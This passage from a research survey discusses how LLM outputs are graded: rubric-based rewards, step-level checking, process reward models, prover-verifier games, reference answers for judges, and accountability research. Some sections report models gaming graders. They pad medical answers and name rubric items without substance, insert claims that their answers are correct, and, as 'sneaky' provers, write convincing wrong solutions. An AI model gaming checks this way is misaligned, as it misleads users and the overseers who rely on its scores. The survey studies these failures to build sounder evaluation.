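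*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames the way rubrics add up points. Suppose a patient has symptoms of a stroke, and a rubric has five equally weighted criteria. An answer that lists the warning signs, mentions rest, offers follow-up advice and includes a disclaimer scores 80%, even if it doesn't tell the patient to call an ambulance. If the warning signs and the ambulance are grouped so that they count only when both are present, the score still only falls to 60%, because the other three criteria continue to add up.

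The researchers tested this incentive before training by editing answers to 300 medical questions. Adding the name of a relevant item without discussing it raised the ordinary reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it. When the criteria were grouped, adding the name no longer helped.

They then trained Qwen3-4B with several versions of the reward. In the table, coverage is the score on HealthBench's conversation-specific criteria, and appropriateness is the score on its consensus criteria, which they did not use in training. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, rewrites each group as one criterion and adds a condition that voids it, such as delaying urgent care.

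| Training reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with a lower limit on answer length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| ProRubric | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Coverage rose in every trained version while appropriateness fell. Training on the sum made answers four times as long. Asked about a baby with a fever, the model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' consensus criteria, one of which required that the referral not be buried in the text. Appropriateness therefore measures presentation as well as whether the advice is right.

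Length alone does not explain the fall. The lower limit shortened answers by 42% but hardly improved appropriateness, while ProRubric's answers scored higher even though they were more than three times as long as the original model's. In medicine, giving one score for the whole list worked about as well as ProRubric, so a rubric can be a useful guide to an overall judgment even if adding up its criteria gives the model a bad incentive. But in science, ProRubric worked clearly better than a single score, and in creative writing even the ordinary sum improved the answers.

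Putting all the criteria into one group prevents minor points from making up for a major omission, but it gives the model less to learn from. In a test with a single group, about two thirds of the sets of sampled answers had the same reward for every answer, so those sets provided no information about which answers were better.

Models can also learn to add statements that their answers meet the criteria. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that answers could receive high scores because they included statements that they were correct. To prevent this, it requires the judge to quote the part of the answer that supports each verdict, and removes credit if the quotation is missing or is only a heading. Other remedies change the rubric. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out criteria at each training step so that the model can't adapt to a fixed list, and *RubricArmor* (2026) looks for defects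 in the rubric and repairs them before training begins.

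## Checking reasoning step by step

In step-level checking, the grader goes through the reasoning in order and looks for the first invalid step. Claim-by-claim grading instead treats each claim separately, even though reasoning steps depend on one another. Outcome checking compares only the final answer with the correct one.

Suppose the problem is to solve 12 − (x + 3) = 5, and a solution has these three lines.

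| Line | Does it follow from the line before? |
|---|---|
| 12 − x + 3 = 5 | No, removing the brackets gives 12 − x − 3 = 5 |
| 12 − x = 8 | No, subtracting 3 from both sides gives 12 − x = 2 |
| x = 4 | Yes |

The solution reaches the correct answer, 4, because its two sign errors cancel. With only the first error, the answer would have been 10. An outcome check passes this solution, but a step-level check rejects it at the first line. Someone who only needs the value of x can use the answer, but a student who learns the method will get other problems wrong.

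Like claim-by-claim grading, step-level checking should make graders less dependent on polish. There is one right way to remove those brackets, and a heading or a boxed final answer doesn't change it. A step check should also catch the neatly laid out bad arithmetic that graders accepted in Zhou's experiment. These are only reasons to expect an improvement. The main tests of step checking measure how many errors a checker finds, and don't test whether the verdict changes when the same solution is presented in different styles.

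### Early experiments with step labels

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind trained a 70-billion-parameter model on the GSM8K school math problems (*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, 2022). One version learned to imitate worked solutions, and another learned only from whether its final answers were right. The model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a majority vote or one of two reward models selected one. The outcome reward model had learned to predict whether the final answer was right, and the process reward model had learned from human judgments of individual steps. For each system, annotators checked the reasoning in 200 solutions with correct final answers.

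| Model learned from | Selection method | Wrong final answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Worked solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Worked solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Worked solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |

The two kinds of training led to similar numbers of wrong answers, but the model that learned only from final answers more often reached a right answer by bad reasoning. One of its solutions had the correct answer, that a man uses 12 face masks every two days, but included the statement "there are 2 days in a day". The last column is imprecise because raters often disagreed. The 19.8% figure would be 7.9% if an error counted only when both raters marked it, and 31.7% if one rater was enough.

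To train the process reward model, annotators compared each solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake, meaning a step that was false or that the model would have to undo to reach the right answer. Uesato and colleagues discarded about 20% of the data because annotators disagreed too often or the problem was ambiguous, which left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels. The outcome reward model was trained without these step labels, yet its predictions agreed with them more often (85%) than with the final-answer labels it was trained on (77%). Uesato and colleagues warn that this result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step rarely leads to a right answer.

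OpenAI then collected step labels on a much larger scale. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) had people mark each step as positive, negative or neutral, using neutral for steps that were ambiguous or technically valid but unhelpful. The dataset, PRM800K, has 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 competition problems. The researchers mostly showed labelers solutions with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current reward model. In a simulation, labels from this kind of selection were about 2.6 times as useful as labels on randomly chosen solutions.

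Their process reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution:

score = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Multiplying the probabilities of ten steps at 0.95 each gives a score of 0.60, and twenty such steps give 0.36. A longer argument has more places to go wrong, but a solution could also lose points just for splitting the same argument into smaller steps.

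When the process reward model chose among many solutions to each of 500 test problems, the chosen solution had the right final answer 78.2% of the time. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the figure was 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two reward models had been trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also ran a smaller comparison using the same solutions for both methods, with the large reward model standing in for human labelers. Training on step labels again gave better results. All of these results count right final answers, so they don't show how often the chosen solutions were free of errors.

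### Finding the first error

Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, tested the checking itself. They collected 3,400 solutions from 12 openly available models, and experts with doctoral-level mathematics marked the first error in each or declared it sound. A checker's score is

F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

where a is the share of flawed solutions in which it finds the first error and b is the share of sound solutions it accepts. A checker that accepts everything scores zero, so leniency alone can't produce a good score. The score is demanding in another way too. A checker may reject a flawed solution but blame the wrong step, which *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) treats as a separate kind of mistake. That counts as a failure here, even though a developer who only wanted to accept or reject the solution would be satisfied.

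The problems in the table get harder from left to right. The first row gives the share of solutions with a correct final answer that still contained an error, and the other rows give F1 scores.

| | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers with a flawed step | 3.5% | 18.8% | 32.2% | 51.8% |
| Math-Shepherd reward model | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 |
| Reward model trained on PRM800K | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 |
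| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 |

On the hardest problems, more than half of the solutions that an outcome check would have passed were flawed. These solutions came from 2024 models, so the share may be lower today. Math-Shepherd did badly partly because its training labels came from outcomes. Each step was labeled by how often a model continuing from it reached the right answer, so a wrong step gets a good label if later mistakes or corrections make up for it. o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering, did far better than models trained specifically to check steps.

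Later tests use harder problems. *Hard2Verify* (2025) covers open-ended ones at the limit of what models could then solve. GPT-5 was the best at both labeling steps and finding the first error. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close on labeling but, like most other models, fell behind on finding the first error. Asking for a verdict on every step, then taking the first rejected step as the error, helped these two models most but could make weaker ones worse. Newer models probably do better.

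Good step labels are still valuable. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares reward models on ProcessBench. The best model overall had trained on many step labels, while one trained on automatically guessed labels scored very low. Because manual labels are expensive, *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026) constructs flawed solutions and uses symbolic checks to identify the first wrong step. These labels are reliable, but the mistakes may not resemble those that graders meet in practice.

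Mao and colleagues, whose judges struggled with students' exam answers, also had language models write 224 solutions to the same problems in the role of students. The same experts marked these solutions. The table shows how often each judge's score was off by at least two points, and the results give some reason for concern.

| Judge | Solutions by models | Solutions by students |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.8% | 28.7% |
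| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 17.4% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 26.9% | 41.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.4% | 48.7% |

The models' solutions were easier to grade even though the researchers extracted more flawed passages from them (328) than from the students' work (278). The students' next steps were also harder for a language model to predict. The judges scored whole solutions against a marking scheme rather than looking for the first error, so this is only indirect evidence about step checking. But it suggests that a checker tested on models' mistakes may be less reliable on people's.

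### Errors that a step check can miss

A solution can prove the wrong thing even if every step is valid. Suppose the task is to show that if n² is even, then n is even. A solution starts with an even n, writes it as 2k, and correctly concludes that n² = 4k² is even, which proves the converse instead. A grader who checks only that each line follows from the one before will find no mistake, so someone also has to compare the conclusion with the question.

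Missing cases cause similar trouble. A proof that n² + n is even for every whole number might handle even n correctly but leave out odd n. Zheng and colleagues told annotators to count missing conditions and justifications as errors, but an omission has no obvious location, so two careful graders could assign it to different steps.

Graders may not agree on what a step is. Some of the models in ProcessBench broke their solutions into many fragments, and others put several deductions in one paragraph. Zheng and colleagues had a language model divide all the solutions again, which changed the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases. Even with uniform steps, the first three experts agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 80.1% of the sound ones. Steps after an error are harder still to judge, because a deduction can follow correctly from a false line, so graders in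 ProcessBench look only for the first error. Lightman and colleagues also stopped labeling at the first error, but their reason was to keep the comparison with outcome labels simple and the labeling effort similar.

A rigorous style can also mislead a step checker without knowledge of the subject. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes an AI agent that accepts no deduction until it has checked it. On a small set of difficult proofs, the agent found subtle errors that graders of the whole proof missed. But it accepted some false proofs written in a rigorous style, because the underlying model lacked knowledge of the field's conventions. A program that checks proofs written in a formal language doesn't have this weakness. A model trained against a step checker can also learn to exploit the checker's systematic mistakes, as *VeriGate* (2026)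 points out.

Finally, a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached the answer. Uesato and colleagues note that most of the reasoning may happen inside the network. This matters little for judging whether a proof is correct, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on how the model found it. It matters more if a developer reads the steps to predict how the model will behave on other problems, or to find out whether it is being deceptive.

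### Training models to write checkable solutions

A developer can also train the model to write solutions that are easier to check, instead of improving the checker. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model from the GPT-4 family only to get school problems right, and its solutions became longer and eventually almost unintelligible. According to OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people given 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors on these as on solutions from less heavily trained models.

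In one remedy, researchers train two models in alternation. The prover writes solutions, and the verifier, a model with about a thousandth of the prover's training compute, predicts whether they are correct. The prover earns a reward for convincing the verifier, with correct solutions when its role is "helpful" and incorrect ones when its role is "sneaky". The researchers add the sneaky solutions to the verifier's training data for the next round, so the same trick stops working.

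A solution that scores v points above the average for its batch gets a reward of v if its correctness fits the prover's role and −v if it doesn't. Any solution that scores at or below average gets −1. A helpful prover can therefore lose more for an unconvincing right answer than for a convincing wrong one. A reward that put correctness first worked worse. Under that reward, the helpful and sneaky solutions quickly developed different styles, and Kirchner and colleagues suspect that the verifier then learned to recognize this surface cue instead of the errors. With the reward they preferred, a small classifier could easily distinguish the two roles in the first round but did little better than chance in the last.

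To test whether the solutions were also easier for people to check, Kirchner and colleagues collected 15,983 judgments from 75 contractors, again with a limit of 45 seconds. Each contractor saw equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so accepting more answers could not by itself raise accuracy. Contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions from the end of training about as accurately as those the model wrote before training. The prover solved many more problems than it had before training, but its accuracy rose only about half as much as it did when trained for correctness alone. The researchers call this shortfall a legibility tax.

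The method protects graders less well against a model that tries to mislead them. In a pilot study, people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions as training went on. This result is weak, because the ten participants saw the rounds in order over a month and may have grown tired. The method also depends on the choice of verifier. Training was unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's compute. When the verifier was as large as the prover, people found the resulting solutions hard to follow.

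These experiments all used one set of easy problems with known answers. Training counted a solution as correct if its final number was right, so it could reward a solution with two errors that cancel out. No one seems to have repeated the work with human graders and harder problems yet. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, address the loss of accuracy by separating the job of solving a problem from the job of making the solution checkable, as Kirchner and colleagues had suggested. They first train a solver only to be correct, then train a second model to translate its solutions into a form that weaker systems can check. This requires an extra model call per answer, and the translation, like any rewriting before grading, has to preserve the solution's mistakes.

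### Labeling time

If the correct answer is known, grading the final answer takes a person a few seconds and a program almost no time. Uesato and colleagues just matched whole numbers. To label the steps, someone has to read and follow the entire solution. The correct GSM8K solutions in Fein and colleagues' test averaged 171 words, which take about 43 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, not counting the time to check them.

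PRM800K has almost 11 labels per solution. If each label took 20 seconds, labeling a solution would take about three and a half minutes and labeling the whole dataset about 4,400 hours. Harder problems also need more people. Zheng and colleagues gave each solution to between three and five experts and discarded about 30% of solutions because no three experts agreed. If every discarded solution went to five experts, they collected roughly 19,000 judgments, or between five and six for each solution they kept.

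Lightman and colleagues point out that without an answer key, a grader has to look for the first mistake anyway to decide whether a solution is correct, so recording where it occurs adds little work. Software is cheaper than human graders with or without an answer key. A process reward model can score all the steps in a single pass, while Zheng and colleagues ran most of the general-purpose models eight times per solution and took a majority vote.

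## Giving graders a reference answer or having them solve the problem first

With a reference answer, a grader doesn't have to work out the correct answer before judging a solution. Suppose a shop raises a $100 price by 20% and then cuts it by 20%, and a chatbot answers that the price is back at $100 because the two changes cancel out. A grader who reads only this answer might find the explanation convincing, but one who also has the reference answer of $96 only has to notice that the two prices differ.

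In a solve-first procedure, graders work through the problem before they read the answer, then use their own solution as the reference. The order matters because of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A grader who reads the chatbot's explanation first may look for reasons why the percentages should cancel, while one who starts with the question calculates $120, then $96, and sees the conflict at once. Asking graders for reasons before a verdict doesn't guarantee this, since they can give reasons without solving the problem.

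References written by people cost the most, but they can supply knowledge that an LLM judge lacks. Another model can write them cheaply, but with some errors. Having the judge solve the problem first takes only one more call, but if it makes the same mistake as the chatbot, the comparison will make the wrong answer look correct.

The 2023 MT-Bench paper reported that LLM judges struggled to grade mathematics, reasoning and code. The judges agreed with people more often when the prompt included a model-written answer. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) applied references to free-form factual questions. But *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) checked the 40 references that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench's mathematics and reasoning questions, and found 15 to be wrong or inconsistent. One gave the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error, so a judge that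 followed it would reject every correct answer.

### Questions the judge can't answer

Krumdick and colleagues corrected these references and added 160 questions about business and finance, with reference answers by human experts. Six models answered all 200 questions, giving 1,200 answers. Three annotators with finance degrees graded each answer using the human reference, and marked it wrong if any part was wrong. The researchers left out the 13% of cases without a clear majority verdict. Five of the models then graded the answers with no reference, with their own answer as the reference, or with the human reference.

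The table shows how well three of the judges agreed with the annotators (Cohen's kappa) when choosing between a right and a wrong answer. The second column separates questions the judge had answered correctly from those it had got wrong.

| Judge | Judge's own answer | No reference | Own answer as reference | Human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Right | 0.51 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| GPT-4o | Wrong | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.80 |
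| Llama 3.3 70B | Right | 0.48 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Wrong | 0.27 | 0.19 | 0.80 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Right | 0.12 | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.52 |

Solving the problem first helped these judges a great deal on questions they could answer. On questions they got wrong, it lowered agreement for all five, though the margins of error are too wide to establish the drop for any one judge. A drop is plausible because a judge with a wrong solution could easily favor an answer that shares its mistake. Human references helped most on the questions the judges got wrong.

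When judges graded one answer at a time, seeing their own solutions usually didn't worsen their grading of questions they had got wrong, but it helped little. GPT-4o's kappa on these questions was 0.21 without a reference, 0.24 with its own solution and 0.67 with the human reference. A judge that can answer most of a test will therefore look reliable on average while grading the hardest questions badly.

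Krumdick and colleagues emphasize that a weak judge with good references can beat a strong judge with model-written ones. This was true when judges graded answers one at a time, where Qwen 2.5 7B with human references scored 0.63 and GPT-4o with its own answers scored 0.52. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4o scored higher, 0.64 to 0.56. The annotators used the same human references as the judges, so a mistake in a reference could lead both to the same wrong verdict, which would count as agreement.

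A model can write the reference answer, as long as the answer is correct. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, its answers worked about as well as human references (agreement was 0.61 with GPT-4o's and 0.69 with the human ones, not a significant difference). Agreement was 0.46 without a reference and 0.50 with a reference from an unrelated question. When the researchers changed the human references to give wrong answers in the same style, agreement fell to 0.21, mainly because judges rejected correct answers. A developer can therefore have a model draft the references and pay people only to check them. The drafts should come from a model other than the judge, since judges favored their own answers more when they also used their own references.

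*VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) measured the benefit of reference answers on a larger test of 1,000 reasoning questions, each with one right and one wrong answer. The judges graded each answer separately, so a judge that accepted everything would be 50% accurate.

| Judge | Without a reference | With a reference |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 80.2% | 93.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 78.9% | 95.8% |
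| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.1% | 81.1% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.5% | 44.2% |

The 4-billion-parameter model with a reference answer did much better than the 235-billion-parameter model without one. The smallest Llama didn't improve when given a reference answer, so a judge still needs some ability to compare an answer with the reference.

### Official answers in Taiwanese examinations

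Lin's study of Taiwanese national examinations separates the effect of an official answer from the effect of a rubric's criteria. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered 24 open-ended questions at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six configurations then graded all the answers. They regraded the answers to 12 of the questions twice, once with only the official answer and once with neither the official answer nor the criteria.

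Lin measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. Reliability was 0.880 with the full rubric and 0.888 with only the official answer. When Lin removed the answer too, reliability fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4% of full marks. *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer* (Chalamalasetti and Vajjala, 2026) compared judges with and without a reference in three languages, and its title reports the same leniency.

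Without the official answer, Lin's judges also gave good and bad answers more similar marks. The spread in scores on a typical question shrank to 68% of its size with the full rubric. It stayed the same on a mathematics question and a civics question, which the judges could apparently answer themselves. On questions they could check only against the official answer, it shrank to between 30% and 36%. More reasoning effort barely changed the scores when judges had the full rubric, but when they lacked the answer, it moved their scores closer to those they had given with the full rubric. This fits Krumdick and colleagues' finding that judges need a reference most when they can't answer the question.

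Lin also found that longer answers to the same question tended to score higher, with a typical correlation between 0.60 and 0.74 for every judge. Lin attributes this to the longer answers covering more of what the rubric required. Two comparisons suggest that the judges weren't simply rewarding length. Claude's answers averaged about 520 characters and GPT's about 230, yet both earned about 87% of full marks. GPT's scores also rose from 79% to 93% with more reasoning effort, while its answers stayed about the same length.

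The explanation is plausible, but comparing two models can't rule out a preference for length. If Claude's answers were slightly worse and the judges rewarded their length, the averages could also be equal.

The study is small, and three of the 12 questions had no official answer to begin with. No human marked any of the answers, so high reliability shows that the judges agreed with one another, not that they were right. The judges did pass two basic checks, always giving empty answer sheets zero and giving the official answers 99% of full marks on average.

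*GPBam* (2026), a test based on German public law exams, adds harder checks. Its judges grade an answer that only repeats the facts of the case, and the reference solution to a different case, which is polished legal writing that answers the wrong question. If a judge gives that solution a high mark, the judge is responding to style instead of comparing it with the right reference.

### When the judge overrules the reference

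A reference only helps if the judge follows it. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do so by replacing correct references with false ones. They told judges to grade against the reference, so an answer that matched the false reference counted as correct and the true answer counted as incorrect. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, such as one person's name for another's. Others were plausible alternatives written by GPT-5. The table shows how accuracy on a set of science questions changed after the replacements.

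| Judge | Random replacement | Plausible replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 96.0% → 36.2% | 92.0% → 78.8% |
| GPT-4o | 98.5% → 49.8% | 99.1% → 77.1% |
| Qwen-3-30B | 98.6% → 49.3% | 91.7% → 72.6% |
| Qwen-3-30B, reasoning version | 99.0% → 85.2% | 99.2% → 95.7% |
| GPT-5 | 97.6% → 95.3% | 99.4% → 98.1% |

In most of the errors, the judge rejected an answer that matched the false reference. Larger models weren't consistently better at following the reference, but GPT-5 and the reasoning version of Qwen were much better at it than the other judges in the table.

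Changing the prompt helped only partly. With random replacements, firmer instructions reduced GPT-4o's loss of accuracy on the science questions from 48.7 points to 34.1. Prompting it to reason step by step increased the loss to 66.2 points, because the reasoning gave it more opportunity to rely on knowledge from its training. With plausible replacements, step-by-step reasoning reduced the loss from 22.0 points to 17.8.

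These results measure how closely judges follow the reference, not how accurately they grade. Every replacement reference was false, so a judge that ignored it was right about the facts. Krumdick and colleagues also found that judges sometimes recognized a wrong reference and correctly accepted an answer that contradicted it, although most acceptances in that condition were errors.

If a developer's references are correct, a judge does harm when it overrules one because of its own false belief. One of Lee and colleagues' comparisons suggests this is less common. They selected questions on which the judge's own answer differed from the original reference, then replaced the reference with the judge's answer. Accuracy was almost the same with either reference, so the judges seem to have accepted references that contradicted their own answers. The judges may have been less confident in these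 answers than in the well-known scientific facts in the main test. They also followed false references more often when theques­tion was about something that changes quickly.

A developer can look for both kinds of conflict by having the judge solve each question separately and sending a person the questions where its solution and the reference disagree. This would catch some wrong references and some questions where the judge might overrule a correct reference. It would miss any error that the judge and the reference share.

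### When several answers are right

Even when a question has only one answer, there are often several ways to write it. If the reference is (x + 1)² and the answer is x² + 2x + 1, the judge has to recognize that they are equal. Yan and colleagues found that judges often rejected unsimplified expressions and lists whose values were in a different order from the reference. GPT-4o judged 94.8% of numerical answers correctly, but only 87.1% of those with several values. In a separate category for algebraic expressions, it judged 90.2% correctly overall, but only 78.1% of the equations.

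Yan and colleagues also built a harder set from 1,000 answers on which five judges had split three to two. The best judges were right on 87.9% of them. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, barely above the 70.9% it would have scored by rejecting every answer.

A judge can also treat the reference as a list of everything an answer must say. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), an LLM judge and human raters graded GPT-4o's answers to legal questions against official answers. The judge accepted about 3% of the answers the raters rejected, but it rejected 15% of those they accepted, including some that were accurate but less specific than the reference. The raters, two of the study's authors, had no legal expertise but agreed closely (a kappa of 0.88) because they had the official answers and the relevant documents.

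Summaries are a harder case because two good summaries of an article may have little in common. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found that references helped judges on questions with a single answer but not on news summaries. A judge that saw a correct reference summary was no better at finding errors than one that saw only the summary it was grading. When the judge saw the article, a larger share of its complaints pointed to real errors, but adding a reference summary as well removed 82% of this gain. The judge may have reported harmless differences between the two summaries as mistakes.

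The source is therefore the better evidence for this kind of task. In one of Kumar and colleagues' tests, the worst of three judges given the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.775, while the best without it had 0.587. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares, the share of faulty items and the share of sound items that a judge classifies correctly, so guessing gives 0.5.

Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, reached a more favorable conclusion about open-ended tasks, but they instead measured how often eleven judges, given two answers to an instruction, chose the one human annotators preferred. GPT-4o wrote the references, except when the judge wrote its own.

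| Procedure | Agreement with human preferences |
|---|---|
| Basic prompt, no reference | 72.3% |
| Judge writes its own answer first | 73.3% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with the same prompt | 74.0% |
| Choose the answer more similar to GPT-4o's | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o's answer, with detailed instructions for using it | 79.1% |

The instructions made more difference than the source of the reference. Having the judge solve the problem first raised agreement by only one point over the basic prompt, and using GPT-4o's answer instead of the judge's own added less than another point. The detailed instructions added five points, but they told judges to check facts against the reference and to discourage content that went beyond it. This overcorrects by making the reference the upper limit on how complete an answer can be. For example, a judge might penalize a medical answer for including an important warning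 that GPT-4o had left out.

The second-best procedure directly rewarded similarity in meaning and style. That works if the reference is good and better answers tend to resemble it, but similarity can become a surface cue too. A wrong answer that differs from the reference by one number may look more like it than a correct answer in different words. When Krumdick and colleagues had programs choose the answer whose text was most similar to the human reference, the best program's kappa was 0.38. LLM judges given the same references had kappas between 0.50 and 0.87.

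Shi and colleagues also used references in training. They had Llama-3-8B judge its own answers, with DeepSeek-V3's answers as references, and trained it on the verdicts. Its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval was 73.1%, versus 67.5% when it was trained on verdicts made without references. The win rate again measures an LLM judge's preferences rather than correctness. The gains were particularly large on coding and mathematics, where an answer that resembles a good one is more likely to have the same result.

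Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose another way to handle varied answers. Their method, RevisEval, has a model write a new reference adapted to each answer. This should reduce the penalty for a different but valid approach. However, it gives up the main advantage of solving first, because the model sees the answer before it writes the reference. If the model fails to correct a mistake in the answer, the judge will compare the answer with a reference that contains the same mistake.

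### Preparing references and using them

References take a long time to prepare, but each one can be reused to grade every answer to the same question. Each of Krumdick and colleagues' finance questions took about an hour to create, including its reference. That is ten minutes per answer with the six models they graded, and it would be 36 seconds with 100 models. Model-written references are far cheaper, and Shi and colleagues paid about $40 for 60,000 of them.

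Human grading can be slow even with a reference. The public dataset for *No Free Labels* records a time for each label but doesn't state the unit. The median is 276 among 47 labels in the preview on the dataset's page. If the times are in seconds, a typical label took 4.6 minutes, and all 3,600 human labels would take 276 hours at that rate. Three annotators all marked one answer about a mortgage correct, but their times were 43, 1,116 and 2,767, which in seconds would range from under a minute to 46 minutes. Some of these times may include breaks.

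Solving first adds one LLM call per question if the developer saves the judge's solution and reuses it for every answer. The experiments on solving first described here all used language models, but human raters can also save time by reusing a solution. Suppose a rater needs ten minutes to solve a problem and two minutes to compare an answer with the solution. Grading six answers to the same question would take 22 minutes, while grading one answer to each of six questions would take 72.

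## Requiring graders to give reasons

Solving a problem before grading an answer only works for graders who can solve it, but any grader can give reasons. Developers often ask for reasons, hoping that a grader who has to explain a verdict will look past the presentation. They can ask in four ways, which affect the verdict differently.

| Requirement | What the grader does | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
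| Reasons first | Writes reasons, then decides | The grader may find an error while writing |
| Reasons afterwards | Decides, then explains | A reviewer can check the explanation, but the verdict stays the same unless the grader reconsiders |
| Accountability | Decides, expecting to justify the verdict to someone | The grader may read more critically |
| Process accountability | Decides, knowing that a reviewer will score the reasoning and not the verdict | The grader may follow a sound procedure more closely |

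The effect of requiring reasons depends largely on what graders are allowed to give as a reason. A grader who has to explain why the third line of a solution is valid may notice a sign error there, but may accept the same solution if "clear, thorough and well organized" is a sufficient reason.

### Reasons before and after a human judgment

Analyzing reasons before making a judgment can make the judgment worse. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) compared 49 students' preferences for strawberry jams with experts' ratings. The students tasted five jams, and half of them wrote down why they liked or disliked each one before rating it, according to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*. That half agreed less with the experts than the other students did. In a second experiment, 243 students chose college courses. Students who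 analyzed their reasons and students who evaluated every attribute of every course both made choices further from expert opinion than students who did neither.

Wilson and Schooler's explanation is that searching for reasons can draw people's attention to poor criteria, which they then use to decide. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) add that thinking about reasons can change an attitude when a contrary reason comes easily to mind. This is a plausible risk in grading, because length, headings and references are among the easiest things to mention about an answer. But applying these results to grading is an extrapolation, because the experiments compared people's preferences with expert opinion, whereas a mathematical solution has steps that a grader can check and write about.

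The reasons people give after making a judgment may not be what led them to it. Lieberman (2003) cites experiments in which people confidently explained their behavior even though factors they were unaware of had caused it. A grader who accepted an answer because it looked professional might sincerely say they accepted it because it was accurate. An explanation can still be useful to a reviewer if it is specific enough to check, such as "the second source gives the same date".

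### Expecting to justify a judgment

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews research on when accountability reduces biases, has no effect on them or makes them worse. In an interview published by Government Executive (2017), Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who ran many of the experiments, said that for accountability to help, people have to know before they decide that they will answer to someone. They should respect that audience but not know its views, and they should feel no pressure to defend anything they have already said or done. He also said that most forms of accountability don't improve judgment.

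These conditions make sense together. People have to anticipate objections from every side when they don't know what an audience thinks and so can't simply agree with it. Once they have committed to a position, they tend to look for arguments that support it.

Tetlock's 1983 experiment on first impressions used evidence from a murder trial. In such tasks, people often give more weight to the evidence they see first (a primacy effect), so the order of the evidence can change their verdict. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, report that accountability eliminated the primacy effect and helped people remember the evidence. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's work, the benefit depended on when people learned they were accountable. Graders see an answer's layout before they read its content, so accountability might also weaken the first impression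 that layout creates, though the trial experiment didn't test this.

Tetlock and Boettger's own experiment had the opposite result. They asked 160 undergraduates to predict a student's grade average from the number of hours he studied each week, either 3 or 31. Some also read irrelevant details, such as that he was cheerful or played tennis a few times a month. Half expected to discuss their judgments in a recorded interview, and the rest were told that their answers were confidential. Everyone wrote down their thoughts before predicting, so the two groups differed only in whether they expected to justify themselves.

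The average grade was about 3.0. The table shows how far the predictions were from this average. A larger number means that participants relied more on the hours of study.

| | Hours of study only | Hours of study and irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| Not accountable | 0.58 | 0.32 |
| Accountable | 0.62 | 0.11 |

The irrelevant details removed 45% of this distance for participants who weren't accountable and 82% for those who were. A second task, predicting whether a psychotherapy patient was a child abuser, had a similar result. Accountable participants made more extreme predictions than the others when the additional details were relevant and pointed the same way, so they weren't just being cautious. They used more of the information they had but were no better at recognizing which of it mattered. One participant took the student's cheerfulness as a sign of superficiality, and another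 took his occasional sport as evidence of high energy.

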